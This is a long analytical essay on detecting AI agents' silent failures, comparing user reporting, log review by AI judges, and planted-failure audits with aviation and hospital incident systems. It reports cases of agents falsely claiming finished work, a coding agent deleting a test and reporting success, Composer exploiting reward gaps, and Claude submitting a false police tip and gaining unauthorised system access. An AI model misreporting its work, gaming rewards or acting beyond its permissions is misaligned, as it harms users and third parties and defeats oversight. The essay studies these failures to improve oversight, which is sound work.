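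Whether another reward removes the advantage of a false claim depends on whether it catches the claims that users miss. Suppose users catch 5% of them, so the penalty has to exceed 19. The developer adds an automatic check that independently catches 60%. Together they catch:

1 − 0.95 × 0.40 = 62%

The penalty now has to exceed only about 0.6. If the developer instead adds paid evaluators who read the same closing message and miss the same claims, the catch rate stays at 5% and the penalty still has to exceed 19.

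In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on a mixture of rewards. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added the predicted chance of a heart from the user at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million live user prompts. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more of them and the 0.3 version 28% more. Both had a bubblier tone and scored lower on safety and helpfulness, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Pushing too hard for hearts also taught the chatbot to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!".

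Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model based on hearts sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Meta knew about this bias and had a separate way to judge safety, so it could use the safety reward in the mixture to correct for it. The experiment did not test for false claims about completed work.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its coding agent, Composer, on what users do and say in response to its work. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests for serious faults. In a live comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

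Composer also learned two ways to avoid low scores. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the agent gave an invalid command, so the agent learned to give one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The agent then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In both cases the agent benefited from a gap in the data, much as a bluffing agent benefits when a user says nothing.

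Jackson and colleagues argue that users with real work to do are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each trick becomes a bug report for the training system. This argument has some merit, because real users can object to a trick that no test was designed to catch. Cursor also trains a later model, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks with automatic tests, and reports that this too led the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

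Users can report the trick only if it gets in their way. In the fifteen-file job, the programmer would keep the fourteen completed edits and not complain. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, so if a failure went unnoticed for months, training would have rewarded it long before anyone found it.

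## Can users be helped to notice and report more?

When users catch more failures, an agent gains less by hiding them and developers hear about more of them. Cockpit designers have been trying since the 1990s to help pilots catch more failures, including overlooked mode changes.

A standard mode label is a few letters on the main flight display, so a pilot has to look straight at it. In a simulator study published in 2001, Nikolic and Sarter tested signals that pilots could see from the corner of the eye, which marked when the automation changed mode without a command. Pilots detected more of the changes and responded faster than with the standard label, and the signals disrupted their other visual tasks no more than the label did. Sklar and Sarter found a similar improvement in 1999 with vibrations against the skin.

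Such a signal helps a pilot who didn't look. But nine of the 16 Boeing 747 pilots who missed the wrong submode had looked at its label. A 1998 NASA study by Feary and colleagues addressed that problem with a display that described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming the control mode. In a simulated flight, airline pilots who had first been trained on the logic of the vertical guidance performed better than pilots without that training, and those who also had the new display did better still. No group had the display without the training, so the study can't show how much the display would help a pilot who doesn't know the logic.

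Designers of AI agents could borrow both ideas. In the fifteen-file job, the programmer's screen could show "14 files changed, 1 draft waiting for your approval". She would not need to know about protected folders to see that one file was unfinished. But ordinary software would have to count the changes, because the agent's summary is unreliable.

### Displays of what an agent did

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. Any summary has to be short, but the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files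 but never run them.

The two researchers suggest that an interface could mark any claim of success that no action in the log verified. This would address the fault directly, but the marking is hard to automate. In one sample, an AI model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder judged to be unsupported by the log.

Other researchers have built displays from the log itself. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's steps as a flow diagram with failed steps in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions, using the diagram for half and an ordinary log for the rest. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. In a similar test with eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) raised accuracy from 80% to 93%.

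These are large improvements in how well people understand a record when asked about it, but neither test measured whether people would notice a failure unprompted. When eight experienced users tried VibeTrace on longer tasks, they looked up the parts they had questions about instead of following the whole record. A step also turns red only if it fails visibly, so code that runs without errors but doesn't subtract refunds would look like any other step.

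Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people found errors in a web agent's work. They first tried three designs for hand-made summaries of that work on 12 people. People caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart, 12 of 23 with a written account that linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, which may explain some of the difference.

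The researchers then built the list into a full interface and compared it with the ordinary display on balanced tasks. This was the experiment in which people caught no more wrong answers but became more confident in the ones they accepted. They did find errors sooner, after 230 seconds on average instead of 271. A likely reason for the false confidence is that the interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, whether or not it had.

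Displaying an agent's reasoning carries a similar risk. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers who missed flaws in a model's reasoning still reported high trust in it. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning because there was too much of it, and one often approved an agent's requests without much thought when in a rush. Eight of the 22 people in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

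*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing users only the choices that matter, such as an agent's decision to drop incomplete records from an analysis, along with the evidence for each. This could save users a lot of reading. The paper's main experiments measured how well AI models pick out such choices, so they don't show whether people given the list would catch more failures.

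### Involving people in the plan

Another approach is to involve users before the agent finishes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) divided 248 people into four groups and had them use an agent for six simulated errands, such as booking a flight. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and the fourth had to accept whatever the agent did.

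The plans for three of the errands were flawed, but most people trusted them anyway. Of those who had to accept the plan, 3% to 21% distrusted it, depending on the errand and the group, compared with 7% to 27% of those who could edit it. Overall, involving people in the plan or the actions did not make them better at telling when to trust the agent.

The effect of involving users depended on where the mistake was. In one errand, to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, the plan put both transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. In a travel errand, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 5% of people got the right result when the agent acted alone, and about 22% did when they reviewed each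 action. But when the agent's plan for setting an alarm was correct, letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. Involvement in both stages also made the work more demanding.

### Practice with rare failures

A user who knows what can go wrong can check for it. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first half of the experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues then showed them how their first three programs had done, and the participants fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second half.

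They went beyond the required check in about 92% of cases in both halves. But in the second half they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 20 of 35 cases, up from 15 of 36 in the first. They also understood that evidence better, recognising the defect in 19 of those 20 cases, up from 11 of 15.

Every participant received the feedback, so there is no comparison group to show whether it caused the improvement. By the second half, participants had also practised with the agent and the interface, and had learned what kind of experiment they were in. One said that failing a task after feeling sure of it suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", which few people would expect at work. Dissanayake and colleagues randomised the order of the task sets, and the improvement remained when they adjusted for task difficulty, but they still list learning, the particular tasks and their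 order as possible explanations. The improvement also came within a single session. One lesson may not last, since drivers who read about a limit of their cruise control but never encountered it tended to forget it within weeks.

Airlines send pilots back to the simulator to counter forgetting. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it catches them. Overseers who miss too many could take a break or retrain. Planted errors would also let a developer estimate how many false claims users catch, which isn't possible from reports alone. However, the method is a form of workplace surveillance, and someone has to make sure that no planted error ends up in real work. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on research in other fields and have not tested the idea on users of agents.

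### How aviation collects reports

Aviation also has a system for people who know that something went wrong but might keep quiet. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

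NASA runs the system because pilots would hesitate to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. The FAA has bound itself not to use the reports in enforcement, except for those about accidents or crimes, which fall outside the system. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days and has a clean recent record. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their own mistakes promptly.

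NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, read the reports and warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards. If a report is unclear, an analyst can phone the person who sent it. NASA waits until after any such call to remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, so it can ask questions and still protect the reporter's identity.

The captain's report on Lion Air flight 043 left out the stick shaker, but a phone call could have improved it. An analyst who knew the Boeing 737 could have asked whether he had felt or heard anything else unusual, and he could have answered without understanding the cause. The call would probably have come too late to stop the next morning's flight, because the ASRS is designed to find recurring hazards, not to ground a particular aircraft overnight.

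NASA warns users of its database that it has not verified the reports and that they can't show how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and some kinds of people and events are more likely to appear than others. The waiver probably adds to this bias, because it gives pilots more reason to report a missed altitude, which could bring a penalty, than a confusing display that led to no violation. At best, a count of accurate reports about separate events gives the minimum number of events that occurred.

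### Reporting a flaw in an AI system

No system this unified exists for AI. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems, legal protection for people who investigate them in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw. The centre would address the problem that led to the TWA crash. The legal protection resembles the FAA's promise, but it mainly helps researchers, who may break a company's terms of use by probing its system. It would not make reporting worth the time for the programmer with the missing edit, who has broken no rule.

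Channels differ in how much evidence reaches the developer with a complaint.

| Where the user reports | What the developer typically receives |
|---|---|
| Thumbs down in a chatbot | A score, and in some products the whole conversation |
| Feedback command in a coding agent | A comment, and in some products the session's history |
| Post on Reddit or X | A description or screenshot, if anyone at the company sees it |
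| AI Incident Database | A link to a published account |
| Security bug bounty | Written steps for reproducing the fault |
| Form proposed by Longpre and colleagues | A description, the system's version and an identifier for the session |

The agent's log matters more than any other item, because it largely replaces the user's description. If the programmer writes only "wrong" and the log comes with it, a developer can compare the claim of fifteen edits with the fourteen in the log. A session identifier can replace the log only if the company has a copy, which it may not if the agent runs on the user's own computer. Logs can also contain private code or messages, so users need to be able to review them and remove parts before sending. VibeTrace lets users attach a comment to a single step, which would show the developer where to look in a long log. A form could also list common kinds of failure,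 since people recognise failures that they don't recall unprompted.

The earlier invented example shows how much a better form could achieve. Users noticed 10% of the false claims that left a trace, and developers received 5 usable reports from 1,000 failures. Suppose that attaching the log makes every description useful, and that a one-click form doubles the share of users who submit, from 25% to 50%:

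1,000 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.50 = 20 reports

Even if every user who blamed the agent sent a perfect report, the developers would receive only 40 reports. With the old form, a display that raised the share of users who notice the failure from 10% to 40% would also produce 20 reports. With both the display and the new form, the developers would receive 80.

### What extra checking costs

People delegate to an agent to save effort, and checking its work takes some of the effort they saved. One Reddit user in the posts that Mittal and colleagues collected supervised most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it without the agent.

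Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely a failure is and how much it would cost. Suppose 5% of jobs contain a silent failure, and a five-minute check finds half of them. The check saves time on average only if a missed failure would cost more than:

5 minutes ÷ (0.05 × 0.50) = 200 minutes

A missing edit to a file that nobody uses doesn't meet that standard, but a payment that was never sent may well do.

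Warnings can direct users' checks to the jobs most likely to have failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs fail, and a warning appears on 80% of the failed jobs and 10% of the good ones. That gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 30% of the warned jobs contain a failure. For those jobs, checking is worthwhile if a missed failure would waste more than about 34 minutes. But a user who learns that most warnings are false may start to dismiss them all. The other ten failures come with no warning, and she may now be less inclined to look for them. The alarm described in *CURA* at least lets its operator set a limit on false alarms in advance.

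Requests for approval can wear users out, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. Stopping an agent as soon as something seems odd prevents some harm, as it did for the people supervising OpenAI's web agent, but it leaves the task unfinished.

### Failures that no display or form would bring to a user's attention

Displays and forms help only if the evidence of a failure reaches the user and she can judge it. When a storage service confirms a save it never made, the agent's log records a success, so even a display that counted the logged changes correctly would include the unsaved file. Likewise, displaying a model's unfaithful reasoning more clearly would only make a false account easier to read.

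Sometimes users see the evidence of a failure but don't recognize it. A person who doesn't know tax law can watch an agent apply an outdated rule, step by step, and see nothing wrong. Other failures appear only across many users. If an agent recommends one supplier slightly more often than it should, each customer sees a single reasonable recommendation and has nothing to report.

Some users also welcome the failure. Simulated users rewarded a chatbot's harmful encouragement. A real user like them could see the whole conversation, with a feedback button right beside it, but would probably give it a thumbs up.

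## How can developers find the failures that users miss?

Hospitals rely on staff to report harm to patients, much as developers rely on users to report failures. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, compares staff reports with medical records. It uses a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers picked out cases with signs of possible harm, and doctors then read those patients' records and identified 302 harmful events. Hospitals answered questions about 293 of these events, and staff had reported 40 of the 293 (14%).

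Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. They reported 2 of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability, and 38 of the other 275. The kind of event mattered much more than its severity. Staff reported every fall, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and is plainly wrong, while an infection develops slowly in someone who is already ill. Hospital administrators worried that the reports were drawing safety work towards falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots. Developers who rank an agent's faults by the number of reports could likewise neglect the faults that develop slowly.

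The office also asked administrators why staff had not reported the other 253 events.

| Explanation | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| Staff usually report this kind of event, but did not this time | 25% |
| No visible error caused the harm | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The event did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
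| Such events happen often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| Administrators gave no reason | 2% |

Most of these explanations concern events that staff probably saw but did not consider reportable. Many users of AI agents treat flattery the same way. If staff had also reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the rate would have risen only to 38%. However, the explanations are administrators' guesses, made about two years later, and staff might have given different ones.

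Doctors could find only harm that had left some sign in the medical records, so the true number of events was probably higher. Some hospitals may also have failed to find or hand over old incident reports, in which case staff had reported more than 40.

A later study suggests that the problem has persisted. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, examined patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the office could not tell whether another 16% were. The later study also counted events that hospitals had captured through other kinds of surveillance, so the lower share of missed events may not reflect an improvement.

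Even obvious harm can go unreported. One study listed in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay.

Administrators still valued the reports they received, because a nurse who was present can often explain how the harm happened in more detail than other sources. Of the 40 reports in the 2012 study, 28 led to investigations and 5 to policy changes.

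### Reading the flight data

Many airlines look for problems without relying on pilots to report them. They routinely copy the data that aircraft record on ordinary flights and use software to search it for anything outside set limits, such as an approach flown too fast. If the MD-88 captain had overshot his altitude on a real flight, such a search could have flagged it even if he hadn't mentioned it. A recording of the autopilot's modes would also have shown that he was wrong to say altitude capture "didn't arm".

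The recording would not show what the pilot had expected the autopilot to do. At some airlines, a trusted go-between can ask the crew in confidence. This approach finds the event in the data and relies on the pilot only to explain it, so it can work even if the pilot noticed nothing unusual.

The software flags only what someone has programmed it to detect, so it would miss a pilot whose mental model was wrong but whose aircraft stayed within the limits.

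### Looking for unhappy users

OpenAI's search for unknown faults in ChatGPT starts with the user's reaction. Sheahan uses AI models, called AI judges, to review past conversations from users whose settings allow it. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change. They explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. AI models then group these diagnoses to find recurring faults.

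The judges can find faults without a list of what to look for. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do such work. The user waited for hours and became frustrated. A judge noticed that ChatGPT's progress reports contradicted each other and inferred that they were false.

The method also reproduced known differences between ChatGPT models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o. This is a useful check, but it shows only that the judges can find faults people were already discussing.

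Developers sometimes need the user's reaction to identify a failure. In the case of the deleted spreadsheet rows, a judge who read only the ambiguous request and the code might have criticised ChatGPT for not asking what the user meant, but could not have known without the user's complaint that ChatGPT had guessed wrong.

A user's worsening mood can also help developers find a failure the user has not noticed. One distressed user asked ChatGPT to rewrite messages begging another person for money. ChatGPT first cautioned against asking for money, then helped with what may have been a scam. A judge noticed the conversation because of the user's distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, because the user was not upset about ChatGPT's behaviour.

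This method misses users who believe a false claim of success, because their mood doesn't worsen. It may also miss users who notice a failure and leave without saying anything, and silence was common in the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied.

Sheahan's finding that conversations with a worsening mood are about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules does not mean that they contain most of the violations. Suppose, for illustration, that the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and that these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. Their share of all the conversations with violations is:

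(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) = 9.5%

The other 90% or so of the violations are in conversations where the user's mood did not worsen. The method is good for finding examples of unknown faults, but a developer who relied on it alone would miss most of the violations.

### Reading sessions whatever the user's mood

AI judges can instead read every session. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used them on about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce, where Zhang works. The judges looked for agents that oversold their success, for example by declaring an unfinished task complete.

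In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests. It couldn't convert one test, so it deleted that test, then reported that it had converted them all. A user who read only the report would have had no reason to complain, but the agent's recorded reasoning included the deletion, so a judge could compare the reasoning with the report.

The judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. "Severe" meant that the behaviour was blatant and persistent, or had serious consequences. The two rates differ so much that neither can safely be applied to agents in general. Zhang also took particular care to avoid false alarms among the severe cases, so the judges may have missed some real ones.

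Developers who search for failures without relying on complaints can find the ones people reported and others they didn't. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its automated review of internal coding sessions flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as additional incidents.

### When the person harmed is not the user

An agent can also harm someone who has never used it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it should not have. Some of these websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

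The best-known case began on 18 July 2026, during an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the tip form as a member of the public who recalled seeing someone matching the description nearby, and left the name and contact details blank.

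The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

No user could have reported this failure, because the test ran automatically. The police had the tip in their records, but nothing in it showed that an AI agent had written it. A detective who followed it up without success would probably have blamed an unreliable witness. People outside a conversation with an AI agent may see the damage clearly but not know that the agent caused it, let alone which developer to tell.

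Anthropic had the evidence in its own logs from the first night but, as on the *Royal Majesty*, nobody read the record until long afterwards. Anthropic began reviewing old tests in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered lower-risk until last. According to Novaknown, it found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude had sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the delay.

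Reviewing the most dangerous tests first was reasonable, but the delay may have allowed other failures. According to Novaknown, which drew on other news reports, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August. The government processed none of them. Anthropic ended the test that had produced the false tip on the same day it found the tip. If it had found the tip in July, it might have examined its other website tests sooner, though that might not have prevented the applications.

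Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. The false tip had little impact partly because a spam filter happened to stop the email that would have announced it.

### Estimating what both sources miss

A developer who has user reports and a log review still needs to know how many failures are missing from both. The hospital inspectors addressed this problem by closely examining a random sample. This worked because harm was common, affecting about 27% of patients. If an agent's serious failures occur in one session in 10,000, a random sample of 780 sessions will probably contain none.

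Another approach uses the overlap between two sources. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For failures, let n1 be the number that users report, n2 the number that a log review finds, and m the number found by both. If the review is just as likely to find a failure that users reported as one they did not, then the reported share of its findings, m/n2, should be close to the reported share of all failures, n1/N. The total is therefore:

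N = n1 × n2 / m

An invented case shows how badly this can go wrong. An agent has 1,000 failures, of which 100 are visible and 900 silent.

| Invented figures | Visible | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that occurred | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Users reported | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Log review found | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Found by both | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The developer sees 50 user reports, 140 findings from the log and 25 failures in both:

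N = 50 × 140 / 25 = 280

The true total is 1,000. The two sources have found 165 different failures between them, so the developer concludes that about 115 remain when the real number is 835.

The estimate is too low because user reports and the review are both more likely to catch visible failures. The review finds half of the visible failures but only a tenth of the silent ones, so visible failures are overrepresented in its findings. Users reported 25 of its 140 findings, or 18%, and the formula assumes that they reported the same share of all failures, when they actually reported 5%.

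Separating visible failures from silent ones helps only with the visible ones, for which the formula correctly gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. Users report no silent failures, so the overlap is zero and the formula cannot estimate how many there are.

The same bias can make a review look perfect. If the review finds everything that people reported, as OpenAI's did, then m equals n1 and the estimated total equals n2. The formula then implies that the review missed nothing, even though there may be many failures that neither people nor the review can detect.

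When two sources tend to catch the same failures, their estimate of the total is best treated as a minimum. If they tend to catch different failures, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. A developer therefore needs to know what each source tends to miss, which the counts alone don't show.

### Planting known failures

A developer can get some of that information by planting a known number of failures. Airports do this with luggage screeners. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them.

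In the invented case, the developer could add 100 silent failures to copies of old logs and run the review on them. If it finds 10, its estimated catch rate is 10%. Since it found 90 real silent failures, the estimated total is:

90 / 0.10 = 900

Adding the 100 visible failures gives the correct total of 1,000. This estimate is uncertain, though, because a review that finds 10 out of 100 could have a true catch rate between about 5% and 18%, so the number of silent failures could be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800. Even so, the developer would know that 280 was far too low.

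The planted failures also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. Developers can plant only failures they can imagine, and these are probably easier to find in a review than the ones nobody has thought of. If there are 900 silent failures and the review catches 10% of them but 30% of the planted ones, the developer will estimate that there are only 300.

Failures that a developer has already found can serve a similar purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. The search had overlooked a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with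 signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the wider search, so they may have been easier to find than incidents it didn't know about. The result also covers only one kind of failure. Anthropic published it 19 days before finding the false police tip, which it considers much less severe than the four incidents.

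Planting failures in copies of old logs tests the review without affecting anyone's work. Testing users is harder, because they have to see the planted failure while believing it might be real. A developer could do this with volunteers who know that some tasks will contain errors but not which ones. The volunteers would probably check more carefully than ordinary users, so their catch rate would overstate how much ordinary users notice.

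### What logs and judges get wrong

AI judges make mistakes, which matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good sessions. In a test where half the sessions contain a failure, 99% of its flags are correct. If only one session in 1,000 contains a failure, about 8% of its flags are correct, and people have to sort through the false ones.

Sheahan tested judges on a collection that contained more misbehaviour than normal conversations do, so a larger share of the problems they flagged may have been false alarms in ordinary use than in the test. More capable judges were better at finding real problems and judging how serious they were, and GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's older models o3 and o1. This is a reason to expect improvement, but a judge can still share an agent's mistakes, especially if both rely on similar models. For example, a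 judge with the same outdated knowledge of tax law as the agent won't flag advice based on it.

Logs also leave out much of what the user wanted. A log might show that an agent deleted 40 files, but not whether the user wanted them deleted. A developer could borrow the airlines' solution and ask, "The agent deleted these 40 files. Did you want it to?" The user would only have to answer, without having to notice the deletion or describe it. If developers asked too many of these questions, people would approve them without reading, as they do other requests, so developers would have to save them for actions that are serious and ambiguous.

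Reviewing logs also raises privacy questions because, unlike with a report, users did not choose which conversations to send. Automated judges reduce the number of conversations that people need to read, but someone who doesn't want the company to examine a conversation may object to a machine doing it too. Sheahan limits review to users whose settings permit it, which respects their choice but leaves gaps. If businesses with confidential work are more likely to refuse, their agents' failures will be missing from both public complaints and the developer's review.

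### Reporting laws and discovery

Incident-reporting laws do little to close these gaps because they generally apply once a developer knows about an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident.

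Both laws mainly address catastrophic harm, so the false police tip would probably not have qualified. But the case shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which would meet a 15-day limit that starts at discovery. If the limit had started when Claude sent the tip, Anthropic would have missed it by more than two months. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers little reason to search harder, since a developer that finds more incidents has more to report.

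Medicare requires hospitals to track harmful events and analyse their causes. Yet hospitals that met this requirement on paper had captured only 14% of the harmful events in the 2012 study. Hospital accreditors told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they would look into how a hospital collected its reports only if they saw evidence of a problem, but a hospital that misses most harm may produce little such evidence.

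Hospitals also have to report certain kinds of harm to the authorities. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that few of the events hospitals had captured reached either the federal agency that runs Medicare or the states. If AI developers had a duty to report incidents, they could likewise miss some and fail to report others they had found. Inspectors could check for missed incidents by planting failures in copies of a developer's logs and counting how many its review finds. They could check for unreported ones by comparing the developer's own list of incidents with what it has sent them.
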